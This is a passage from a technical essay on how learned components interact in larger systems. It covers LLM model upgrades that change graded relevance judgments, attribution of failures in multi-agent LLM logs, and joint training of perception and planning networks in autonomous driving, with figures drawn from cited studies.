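Both experiments are now dated. A single model can now caption a photograph, and many systems consist of a rented language model surrounded by a company's own prompts and programs. Companies usually upgrade these systems by switching to a newer language model and leaving everything else unchanged.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured how this affects a common component, a language model that grades from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other based the grade on how well the passage answered a list of questions that the oldest model in each family had written. The table shows how often the grade exactly matched a human judge's on one of the two query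 sets.

| Upgrade | Direct grade | Grade from questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

Switching to GPT-5 Mini lowered the match rate by 20 points with one prompt and raised it by six with the other, so nobody could have predicted the effect from the model alone. Random variation probably doesn't explain changes this large. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times, the match rate varied by less than 0.1 points.

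Some of the losses resemble the case of the miscalibrated depth model. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5 under the direct prompt, exact matches with the human grades fell by 15 points, but the correlation with those grades rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.547. The newer model apparently judged relative relevance about as well but used the four grades differently. Yu and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes interpreted the criteria too strictly. With a stricter grader, a program that keeps every passage graded 2 or higher would discard passages it used to keep. Engineers could probably fix this by changing the prompt or the cutoff.

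Prompts also leave requirements out, and developers may come to rely on what a model does without being told. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Kästner co-wrote, tested how often models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. It used 60 requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so a developer would have seen little reason to write it down.

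Yang and colleagues then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. When the prompt did not state a requirement, an update lowered compliance by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. One GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew.

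Developers of agents also have the opposite problem, where their own additions hold back a new model. An agent is a language model with a harness, which is the set of prompts, memory, tools and procedures that let it act. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering. They described systems that got better or worse because the provider had updated the model, even though their own team had changed nothing. One said that safeguards built for a weaker model had "turned into shackles" for a stronger one.

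Benchmark evidence for this is thinner. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on scientific research tasks. Replacing OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 raised a simple general-purpose agent's score from 39.4 to 44.0, but several specialised agents did slightly worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI tuned GPT-5 for the common, simple kind of harness. However, the drops may not be real. The specialised data-analysis agent, for instance, fell from 31.1 to 29.6, and each score has a margin of error of about five points.

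A new model can pick up its predecessor's habits from the text it inherits. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a larger Qwen3.5 model took over a smaller one's session history and then showed fewer signs of checking its work, almost as few as the smaller model. Such shifts were weaker in web search tasks.

### Whether the harm is large enough to matter

Most of these results also support the objection that upgrades usually help and the exceptions are small. Wu and colleagues say that a better upstream model often improves the models downstream. In the captioning system, completely correcting any one of the three models raised the share of satisfactory captions. More than three quarters of the cases Yang and colleagues measured stayed the same or improved.

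The best evidence for the objection comes from search components, which find passages for a language model to answer from. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced an older word-matching method with each of three neural ones, on three collections of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions than the older method did. In the most favourable case, the replacement succeeded on 1,422 questions where the older method had failed, and failed on 63 where it had succeeded. On a set of financial questions, the corresponding numbers for the best replacement were 184 and 28.

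Questions that break this way are called negative flips. Testing the search component alone reveals them, so they are not interaction failures by themselves, but how much they matter depends on the next component. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the replacements broke about 2% of the previously successful questions when the next component needed only one relevant passage in the top ten, and 12% to 17% when it needed all the relevant passages. The search component's owners can't tell which figure applies unless they know what the next component does.

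Negative flips are also hard to predict. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates to small language models, with seven to nine billion parameters. The older models solved 43 to 125 problems in one programming set, and each update broke 10 to 17 of these. The broken cases were not simply those on which the old model had been unsure, and no warning sign that Sheng and Lu tested worked best for every task and update.

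The objection therefore seems right about the average upgrade. A team that can try the new model, measure the result and switch back will usually gain from upgrading. The objection is weaker for systems with many components or many unstated requirements. If the rate that Yang and colleagues found held elsewhere, a product that relied on 20 unstated requirements could expect about one drop of more than 20 points per update. Losses can also be large in a single component, as when one pedestrian detector lost a fifth of its score.

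A good average also can't replace the composition rule, which lets engineers install a new component without retesting its neighbours. With learned components, they have to test the whole system after every upgrade. An overall score is not enough, because a gain of 1,422 questions hides a loss of 63. They need to record the inputs on which the old system worked and run the new one on them.

They can also keep the old component running beside the new one. When Irankhah and Arif merged the rankings of the old and new search methods, broken questions in their most favourable case fell from 63 to 12, but the net gain also fell, from 1,359 questions to 997.

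## Finding the component at fault

Engineers can use a record of the inputs on which the old system worked to detect that an upgrade broke something, but not to identify which component to repair. If they repair the wrong one, the fault remains, and if the models are entangled, they may also damage a component that had adapted to the fault. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents asked to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, which the team gave as its final answer, so rewriting the program would not have helped.

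### Checking each part against its specification

If the components have specifications, engineers can find the fault as they would in the tax calculator, by checking each component's output against its input. They go through the components in the order they ran and stop at the first one that received a permitted input and returned an output that its relation R doesn't allow for that input. The next component may have received an input that its specification doesn't cover, in which case nothing it did counts as a violation.

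The search may also reach a component whose input was not permitted even though every earlier component met its specification. In that case the specifications don't fit together. If the search reaches the end without finding anything wrong, the mistake is in the specifications themselves, as with the Mars Polar Lander. So the engineers always find something to repair without having to run the system again.

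Some programming languages do this automatically, using contracts. A contract for a square-root function might require the caller to supply a number that isn't negative, and the function to return a number whose square is close to it. If the caller supplies −4, the program stops and blames the caller. If the caller supplies 9 and gets back 5, it blames the function. In 2002, Findler and Felleisen extended contracts to cases where the caller supplies another function. No program can check everything a function might return, so their system checks each result when the supplied function is called, and blames whoever supplied it if the result breaks the contract.

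### Blaming the step whose correction would have helped

Learned components rarely have an R to check, so researchers who study agent failures use a counterfactual test. A step is decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change, would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one. If τ(i) is the run after step i is corrected, the decisive step is the smallest i for which Z(τ(i)) = 0. Nushi and colleagues similarly had people correct one model of the captioning system at a time and then reran the rest.

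The test doesn't require a rule that gives the right output for every permitted input, but someone still has to know what it would have been at that step.

Often, correcting any one of several steps would have saved the run. For example, a research agent might report a wrong date at step 3, a checking agent approve it at step 5, and a writing agent put it in the answer at step 7. Under the earliest-step rule, step 3 is at fault. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), step 5 is at fault, because a mistake isn't decisive while a later component whose job is to catch it still can. Both rules are defensible, but the second works only if someone has decided what the checker's job was, and that decision is already part of a specification.

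Sometimes correcting a single step can't fix the answer, as when two agents make unrelated errors that are each enough to ruin it. In other cases the agent gives up. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They looked for the earliest change to the company's database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while the goal could still be reached. The agents were weak, failing in 596 of 660 runs, so the share may be quite different for better ones.

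People also disagree about what the corrected step would look like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's illustrations, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so blames a step that another analyst accepts, because the second is happy for the agents to start by writing code. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they might have agreed more often if asked for the single most important one.

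Even when everybody agrees on the correction, someone has to find out what would have happened after it, and one trial isn't enough because language models don't respond the same way every time. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if restarted from step 3 with nothing changed. A useless correction at step 3 would then appear to rescue the run in 30% of single trials. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore recommends running the steps with and without the correction from the same saved state, after checking that the saved state reproduces the original run.

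That check can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and including it removed all the differences. The final outcome was the same in every case and the test involved no language model, so it isn't clear how much such errors distort blame in practice. Many attribution methods avoid the problem by having a person or a model read the log and imagine the corrected run, instead of rerunning anything.

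### How well people and models find the step

The first dataset for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It has 184 logs of failures from 127 systems in which several agents take turns, for example one that plans, one that browses the web and one that writes code. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and some have more than 100 steps. Experts read each log and agreed, over several rounds, on the responsible agent and the decisive step.

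Chen and colleagues labelled 220 failures of their own in a similar way. Before any discussion, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. That is respectable, but because the experts sometimes disagreed, even a perfect reader would sometimes contradict one of them.

Who&When then tested language models on the experts' task in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the decisive error, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step.

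Those figures are now out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same task with simple prompts. Liao and colleagues kept the older GPT-4o but added a procedure called EMFA. It traces how errors spread through the log, picks up to four candidate steps, and asks the model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method matched the experts when it wasn't given the right answer to the original task.

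| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
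| BLADE | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |

The best methods now find the decisive step in about half of the short logs and more than a third of the long ones. Their ranking is uncertain because the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long logs. With so few, one long log would change a method's score by 3.6 percentage points.

A method can also score well by picking the steps where labels usually fall. In the customer-service data and related sets that Naagarajan and Streif used, a rule that always picks the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent gives up, the label by convention marks the point where it did so, which is near the end. On the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.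 Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other datasets.

### Auditing the handoffs

BLADE returns to something like the test by specification. Guo and colleagues apply the idea of a contract to each handoff, where one agent uses what an earlier step produced. The contracts are assumed rather than written: any agent should preserve the meaning of what it receives, not treat a guess as a fact, and respect the task's requirements.

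It uses a model called Jev, which answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. For every step, Jev first estimates which earlier step it mainly relies on, and also whether it repeats, contradicts or repairs one. BLADE then audits the handoffs from at most two likely sources per step. Jev checks whether the information concerns the right entity, version, period, unit and scope, and whether it is complete, and chooses one of nine labels:

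| What the label means for blame | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| The step may have introduced an error | took an unverified claim as fact; used information that doesn't fit the task; misread the source; corrected one error but added another |
| The error came from earlier | passed an existing error on; corrected it without adding a new one |
| Nothing to report | used the source faithfully; did not really use it; the log does not show how |

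In the birthplace example, the agent that wrote "Quincy" misread its source, while an agent that later copied the name into the answer only passed the error on.

Finally, Jev reads the whole log together with these findings and names the decisive step, which can be any step, including one with no finding against it. Guo and colleagues call the findings revisable evidence because an agent's mistake may be corrected later, may not affect the outcome, or may be one of several, and because the audit may have missed the decisive error. In one set of runs with artificially inserted errors, 59.5% of the agent decisions that the audit flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step. On the real failures in Who&When, only 11.9% were, compared with 5.2% of decisions without a finding, so a fixed rule that blamed every flagged decision would have been wrong most of the time.

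Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues made the second dataset by replaying successful runs up to some step and inserting one error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only the runs that then failed, so they know where the fault is. On average across five groups of runs, BLADE found the faulty step in 57.6% of cases and the agent at fault in 66.8%. Without the audit, Jev read the whole log at once and found the step in 52.0%. The gain of 5.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.6.

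The audit seems to produce much of the gain. Telling Jev only which steps depend on which had mixed effects. Adding the audit's findings raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups where Guo and colleagues tested this. The comparison with rival methods is less certain, because Guo and colleagues rebuilt all of those methods to run on Jev. One of them, FALAT, found 20.7% of the decisive steps in long Who&When logs in their test, but 29.1% in Liao and colleagues' table.

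BLADE's contracts are also much weaker than a programmer's. A computer can check that the square of 5 is not 9, but another learned component, with its own error rate, judges whether an agent used its source faithfully.

### Whether there is a fault to find

Failing to find a fault is poor evidence that there isn't one. Every run in *Who&When Pro* contains an error that turned success into failure, yet BLADE missed the faulty step in 43% of runs from a system whose agents debate and 35% of runs from one whose agents work as a pipeline. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, but each has at least one.

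Missing information explains some of the misses. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they were shown, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of its logs. In their own dataset, a model that saw only the outputs found the step 17% of the time. That rose to 30% when it also saw each agent's inputs and setup, and to 33% when it could also rerun the system. In the Magentic-One logs, decisive steps were also harder to find when they came early in the run. The model found 8% of these and 52% of the late ones, probably because an early planning mistake may not show until much later.

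Zheng and colleagues found that models can contain relevant information that doesn't appear in their answers. A small model, Qwen 7B, identified at most 14% of the decisive steps in short logs with any of three prompts. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified 48%. The classifier learned from labelled logs, so some of its success may come from patterns in where experts tend to put the label.

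In and colleagues instead blame the earlier poor scores on benchmarks that allow only one answer per failure, not on the models. This seems too strong, since scores on Who&When have risen several-fold with the labels unchanged, which could hardly have happened if the labels were mostly arbitrary. But their experts did disagree, and better tools won't change that. Better tools also won't find a wrong step in a run where every step was acceptable and only the combination did harm.

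Poor attribution mostly shows that faults are hard to find, and that some failures have no single fault. It doesn't show that the components are correct, but it does make repairs uncertain. An engineer who follows the best current methods will often pick the right agent but the wrong step, and may then change a prompt or a model that had only passed on a mistake made elsewhere.

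## How joint training removes mismatches between components

When engineers cannot tell which component caused a failure, they can train all the components jointly. Joint training works like training a single network, except that it adjusts the weights of every component to reduce the error in the final output.

### How the error reaches the earlier model

Suppose model v turns an input x into an intermediate output z, and model w turns z into the final output ŷ. Under separate training, engineers first train v to bring z close to its own target, such as the measured distance to an obstacle. They then hold v fixed and train w to bring ŷ close to the desired output y, so w has no effect on v.

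Under joint training, only the loss on the final output, L(ŷ, y), remains, and the program adjusts both models to lower it. For a weight a inside v, the program needs the rate at which L changes when a changes. The chain rule of calculus gives this rate as a product:

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂z × ∂z/∂a

Here ∂z/∂a is the effect of the weight on v's output, ∂ŷ/∂z is the effect of v's output on w's output, and ∂L/∂ŷ is the effect of w's output on the loss. Since ∂ŷ/∂z depends on w, the correction to v depends on how w currently responds to v's output.

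A toy car's correct speed, in metres per second, is half its distance from an obstacle in metres. Model v multiplies the true distance by a weight, a, and model w multiplies v's output by another weight, b. At the start, a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, so for an obstacle 20 metres away, v outputs a distance of 18 and w outputs a speed of 9 instead of the correct 10. If the loss is (ŷ − y)², its derivative is −2 × 0.5 × 20 = −20 with respect to a, and −2 × 18 = −36 with respect to b. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss. If the program raises each weight by a thousandth of the size of its derivative, a becomes 0.92, b becomes 0.536, and the speed rises to 9.86. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at about 0.923 and 0.542. Their product is 0.5, so the speed is now correct at every distance.

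Model v still underestimates the true distance by almost 8%, and w compensates. This is the same kind of dependence as in the braking example, where correcting the depth model made the car brake too late. If an engineer set a to 1 and left b alone, the toy car would drive about 8% too fast. Joint training would not make that change, because doing so would raise the loss. If training resumed after the engineer's change, it would adjust both weights until the speed was right again. So w can depend on v's errors without harm as long as the two models keep training together.

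*PlanWAM* (2026) describes this kind of adaptation in a driving system with a component that predicts a numerical representation of the coming scene, a planner that uses it, and a scorer that rates the plans. When the planner and scorer were copied from another version of the system and frozen, the driving score was 93.0 to 93.1 out of 100. It rose to 93.4 when the scorer could adapt, to 93.5 when the planner could too, and to 93.8 when most of the remaining parts could. The score slipped to 93.7 when the predicted representation was pushed closer to its own target. These differences are small, but they fit the argument.

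### The mismatches that disappear

A model trained on its own target can improve by that measure and still make the next model perform worse. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) points out that better forecasts of other road users' movements do not necessarily improve the whole system. One reason, given in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), is that engineers usually train an object detector for average precision over all objects, although nearby moving objects matter most to a driver. Joint training weights objects by their effect on the plan, through ∂ŷ/∂z. This derivative is close to zero for a parked car far off to the side, which hardly affects the plan, and large for a pedestrian just ahead, so the corrections to v concentrate on the pedestrian. With joint training, the engineers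 who replaced the disparity model would not have needed to know beforehand that distant cars should get more weight.

Hand-designed interfaces also lose information. Many driving systems reduce each object to a three-dimensional box, and later components cannot recover anything the box leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A planner that receives only a list of boxes cannot use those reflections to infer that the car is there. If engineers let z be a long list of numbers with no assigned meaning, joint training can make it include whatever helps the final output. Joint training could also repair the four-input system, where retraining w alone could never distinguish c from d, because it could change v's output for one of them.

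Thresholds also cause mismatches. If a detector reports a pedestrian only when its confidence exceeds 50%, the planner receives the same empty report at 49% as at 1%, and neither report causes it to slow down. A threshold also blocks training, because a tiny change in the detector's weights almost never moves its confidence across the threshold. The report then stays the same, so the gradient is almost always zero and the detector gets no correction. Passing the confidence itself to the planner solves both problems.

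Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, tested such feedback in a system that works out from a picture of stacked blocks how to rearrange them. Its vision network gives each block a probability for every surface it might be resting on, and the planner works with these probabilities. On 100 blurred pictures, the system found valid plans for 59 when the vision network was frozen and for 83 when it could be adjusted using the planning error. Both versions solved all 100 clear pictures. The adjustment happened during planning, separately for each problem, so the result shows that the feedback is useful but not how much joint training would gain from it. Unlike most of the driving studies, this one tested deliberately difficult inputs separately.

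### Why nobody can call v correct

The weights 0.923 and 0.542 are one of many solutions for the toy car. Any two weights whose product is 0.5 give the same speeds, such as a = 1 with b = 0.5, or a = 2 with b = 0.25. In the last case, the car drives just as well even though v outputs twice the true distance.

The same holds for larger models. Let h be any operation that can be undone, such as doubling every number or shuffling their order. If v applies h to its output and w first undoes it, every final output stays the same, so the original v and the altered one give the same loss. A specification for v would have to define which values of z are acceptable, and the final task does not determine this. "v is correct" is therefore undefined rather than false. People can only judge v and w together, against the specification or error rate for the final output.

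If the argument is right, asking whether each part of a jointly trained system is correct is like asking whether the left half of a formula is correct. The term "interaction failure" is also no longer useful, because it means a failure that testing each component alone does not reveal, and these components cannot usefully be tested alone. A mismatch between v and w is an error in one large learned component, which tests of the whole system can reveal.

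The argument applies in full only when v has no loss of its own, but in many current driving systems it has one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that "end-to-end" systems now often retain maps, object lists and similar structures, but train them around the final driving behaviour. People can still say that v in such a system mistook a truck for a car. However, training minimises a weighted sum of all the losses, so it may make v less accurate if that improves the driving.

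### Joint training in translation and driving

Machine translation moved from pipelines to single networks about a decade ago. Earlier systems combined separately built parts, such as a table of phrase translations and a model of fluent text in the target language. Neural networks trained to go directly from a sentence to its translation then replaced most of these systems, and Tampuu and colleagues count translation among the successes of end-to-end learning. This is an encouraging precedent for average quality, but the new systems also used a different kind of model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to joint training. Better average translations are also weak evidence about rare errors.

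For driving, *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of v followed by w. A planner proposes up to 30 paths for the car. A prediction model forecasts how nearby road users would respond to each path, and a cost model uses the forecasts to give each path a cost. The cost model's loss is low when the path closest to the human driver's gets the lowest cost. In the joint version, the prediction model is trained on this loss as well as on its own loss for forecasting accuracy.

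Huang and colleagues ran the planner in 200 simulated scenarios of 15 seconds each. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines safety, progress and comfort, it scored 0.79 to 0.82 when they trained the two models separately and 0.89 to 0.90 when they trained them jointly. That is a substantial gain, but only in average performance. The jointly trained system collided in five of the 200 scenarios (2.5%), and there is no collision rate for the separately trained one. A fault that occurs in one scenario in a thousand would have had an 82% chance of not appearing in the test.

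They also removed parts of the cost model, one at a time, and retrained the system:

| Cost model | Forecast error, 3 seconds ahead | Planning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without learned interaction features | 0.585 | 0.793 |
| Without a collision term | 0.626 | 0.854 |
| Without weights that vary with the situation | 0.648 | 0.861 |
| Complete | 0.683 | 0.896 |

Of the four versions, those with worse forecasts planned better, so an engineer who tested only the prediction model would have picked the worst planner. Part of this pattern may have another cause, because each version's forecast error was measured for the path it chose, and some paths probably make other drivers harder to predict. Still, forecasting accuracy seems to have been the wrong standard for this component.

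### UniAD and UniTeD

UniAD, introduced in *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), made joint training prominent in self-driving research. It combines tasks such as tracking, mapping and prediction with planning in one network. Its stages exchange learned lists of numbers, called queries, instead of bounding boxes, partly to reduce the effect of errors in earlier stages. In an interview with the CVPR conference, which named it the best paper of 2023, the developers attributed the results to joint optimisation, the query design and the modelling of relations within a scene.

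UniAD's ablations (tests that remove or change parts of a system) are weaker evidence for joint training than its reputation suggests. According to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024), the ablations tested how the different perception tasks influence planning. That is a separate question from whether joint training improves performance on those tasks. Lan and Hao (2024), in *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, also point out that the developers validated UniAD only in open-loop evaluation, where the system plans for a recorded drive and its plan never affects what happens next. The results are averages over recordings and can't show whether a small mistake would have grown into a crash.

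Later results suggest that the intermediate tasks matter less than UniAD's design implies. A system from *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) dropped UniAD's perception modules and lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 0.71% to 0.43%, again in open-loop evaluation. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) added object detection, scene labelling or both to existing end-to-end planners. For five of them, the average driving score changed by at most 0.3 points out of 100. If anything, these results support the claim that v needs no task of its own, at least for average performance.

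*UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further in merging perception and planning. Its queries for road users, map elements and the car's own plan start as rough guesses with added noise, and the network refines them together. Each query can draw on all the others at every step, so perception and planning can influence each other. Because the network trains on noisy queries, it also learns to plan when its perception of the scene is imperfect.

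To isolate the effect of merging, Zhao and colleagues compared separate and unified designs on NAVSIM, a benchmark of four-second simulations based on real drives. The unified design raised the average score from 86.7 to 89.5 with a planner that refines noisy guesses, and from 84.1 to 88.5 with one that predicts a single path directly. With the first planner, the part of the score that penalises at-fault collisions also improved from 97.6 to 98.8, halving the shortfall from a perfect 100.

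These figures are less direct evidence than they look. Zhao and colleagues use "separate" to describe the network's design, and they also apply it to UniAD, a jointly trained system. The comparison may therefore be between two jointly trained systems, one of which lets its parts exchange more information. It is also unclear how closely the versions matched, because all five sub-scores for the separate version with the noise-based planner are identical to those listed for Hydra-MDP++, another group's system.

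UniTeD's results on Bench2Drive, which simulates whole routes with reactive traffic and many difficult situations, come closer to measuring failures. UniTeD completed 70.0% of the routes without a serious violation, compared with 16.4% for UniAD. DiffRefiner, which has a separate design but was trained on more data, reached 71.4%. The result is weak evidence about latent failures, because failures on 30% of routes are common and the benchmark's makers chose its 44 types of scenario in advance. *AutoMoT* (2026) still describes conventional end-to-end systems as struggling with rare situations.

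### DriveRX

In *DriveRX*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on four tasks together improved its results on all four, compared with training on each task separately using the same amount of data. The model, also called DriveRX, answers questions about photographs taken from a car: which objects matter, what they will do, which actions would be safe, and what the car itself will do. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring its answers.

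| Task | Before this training | Separate | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 31.41 | 24.73 | 32.88 |
| Prediction | 41.51 | 46.59 | 52.20 |
| Planning | 51.16 | 76.11 | 78.63 |
| Behaviour | 50.53 | 55.18 | 62.02 |

The results in the table are weaker evidence about interacting components than they appear, because no task receives another task's answer as input, so there is no interface where a mismatch could arise. The gains presumably come from training shared weights on related questions. Separate training also lowered the perception score, which accounts for much of the eight-point gap on that task.

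All the scores are averages on clean images. The judge was GPT-3.5, whose scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human raters' scores. Diao and colleagues also tested the joint model on images degraded in 15 ways, such as by rain or poor lighting, but they don't report those results for separate training. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether joint training prevents rare failures.

### Cutting the connection on purpose

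Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, tested directly whether the final error needs to reach v. Their robot, JESSI, moves through simulated crowds. A perception module estimates from laser scans where people are and how fast they are moving, and a second network chooses the robot's motion. After the same initial training of the perception module, they continued in three ways:

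| Further training of the perception module | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Time spent over 0.5 m from everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On its own loss and the final one | 94.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| On its own loss only | 94.9% | 0.3% | 88.2% |
| None | 95.1% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

Letting the final error reach the perception module made the robot give people slightly more room, but the robot did not reach its goal more often. Collisions with people were too rare in all three versions for a useful comparison.

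The difference was larger when Van Der Meer and colleagues connected the same perception module to older navigation methods, which assumed perfect knowledge of where people are. In one set of simulations, the obstacles were motionless people, whom the module sometimes failed to detect. Two of the older methods, SARL and CADRL, hit them in 20.0% and 36.3% of runs. None of the three JESSI versions did, including the one with the frozen perception module.

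All three JESSI versions had trained with the module's actual output, including its mistakes, and also received processed laser data directly. Much of the protection against mismatches therefore seems to come from letting w adapt to v and giving w another source of information, both of which engineers can do without changing v.

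## What joint training leaves in place and what it costs

Joint training removes a mismatch between two components only if the mismatch raises the loss on some training example. In the toy car, model v underestimates every distance by almost 8% and model w compensates. Suppose all the training drives were in clear weather, and v's readings happen to be exact in fog. Model w still multiplies them by 0.542, so the car drives about 8% too fast in fog. Neither weight has changed since training ended, so the car has had this latent failure all along, even though every test in clear weather gives the right speed.

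### Rare interactions

Training may leave a fault in place even when the training set contains an example of it, because training lowers the average loss. A fault that adds C to the loss on a share p of the examples adds p × C to the average. If one drive in 100,000 ends in a crash with a loss of 100, the crash adds 0.001 to the average. A change to the weights that prevents the crash but adds 0.002 to the loss on every other drive makes the average worse, so training will not make that change. Engineers can give crashes a larger loss or add more of them to the data, but then they need to know which cases to collect.

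Changing the loss does help with failures that engineers can define. *DriveSafer* (2026) notes that end-to-end driving models still fail catastrophically in a significant number of cases. It adds safety terms to the training loss and guides the system towards safe paths during driving. Together these measures cut the number of NAVSIM scenarios with a score of zero by 48%. Many of the worst failures were therefore avoidable, although the figure doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the guidance.

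Other faults lie in the choices engineers make before training. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends Leveson's hazard analysis to cover data collection, training and verification as well as the car on the road. In an end-to-end system for highway driving, it found hazards that conventional analyses had overlooked and traced them to data quality, network design and the training objective. Joint training can't correct a badly chosen objective because it only makes the system better at meeting that objective.

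### How many examples the whole system needs

Engineers who test a system only as a whole need a great many examples to show that its error rate is very low. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that a system made of meaningful parts can need exponentially fewer examples. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

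For example, suppose a car overlooks an obstacle only if three detectors all miss it, and each misses one obstacle in a million. Suppose also that the failures are nearly independent, in that when the earlier detectors have missed an obstacle, the next one is at most c times as likely to miss it as usual. The chance that all three miss it is then at most c³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ if c is 1.1. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, about four million error-free examples would support the limits on all three detectors' miss rates with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take more than 10¹⁸ examples, and the difference would grow with each added detector.

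Nearly all of this saving comes from the assumption that c is close to 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give some reasons for such assumptions, for instance that cars in a dangerous position are close and so easier to detect. But checking the assumption takes a lot of data. To show that the second detector misses at most one in a million of the obstacles that the first one missed, engineers need about three million such obstacles, and finding that many would mean testing about three trillion. If the three detectors always failed together, perhaps in heavy rain, the chance of missing an obstacle would be 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁸.

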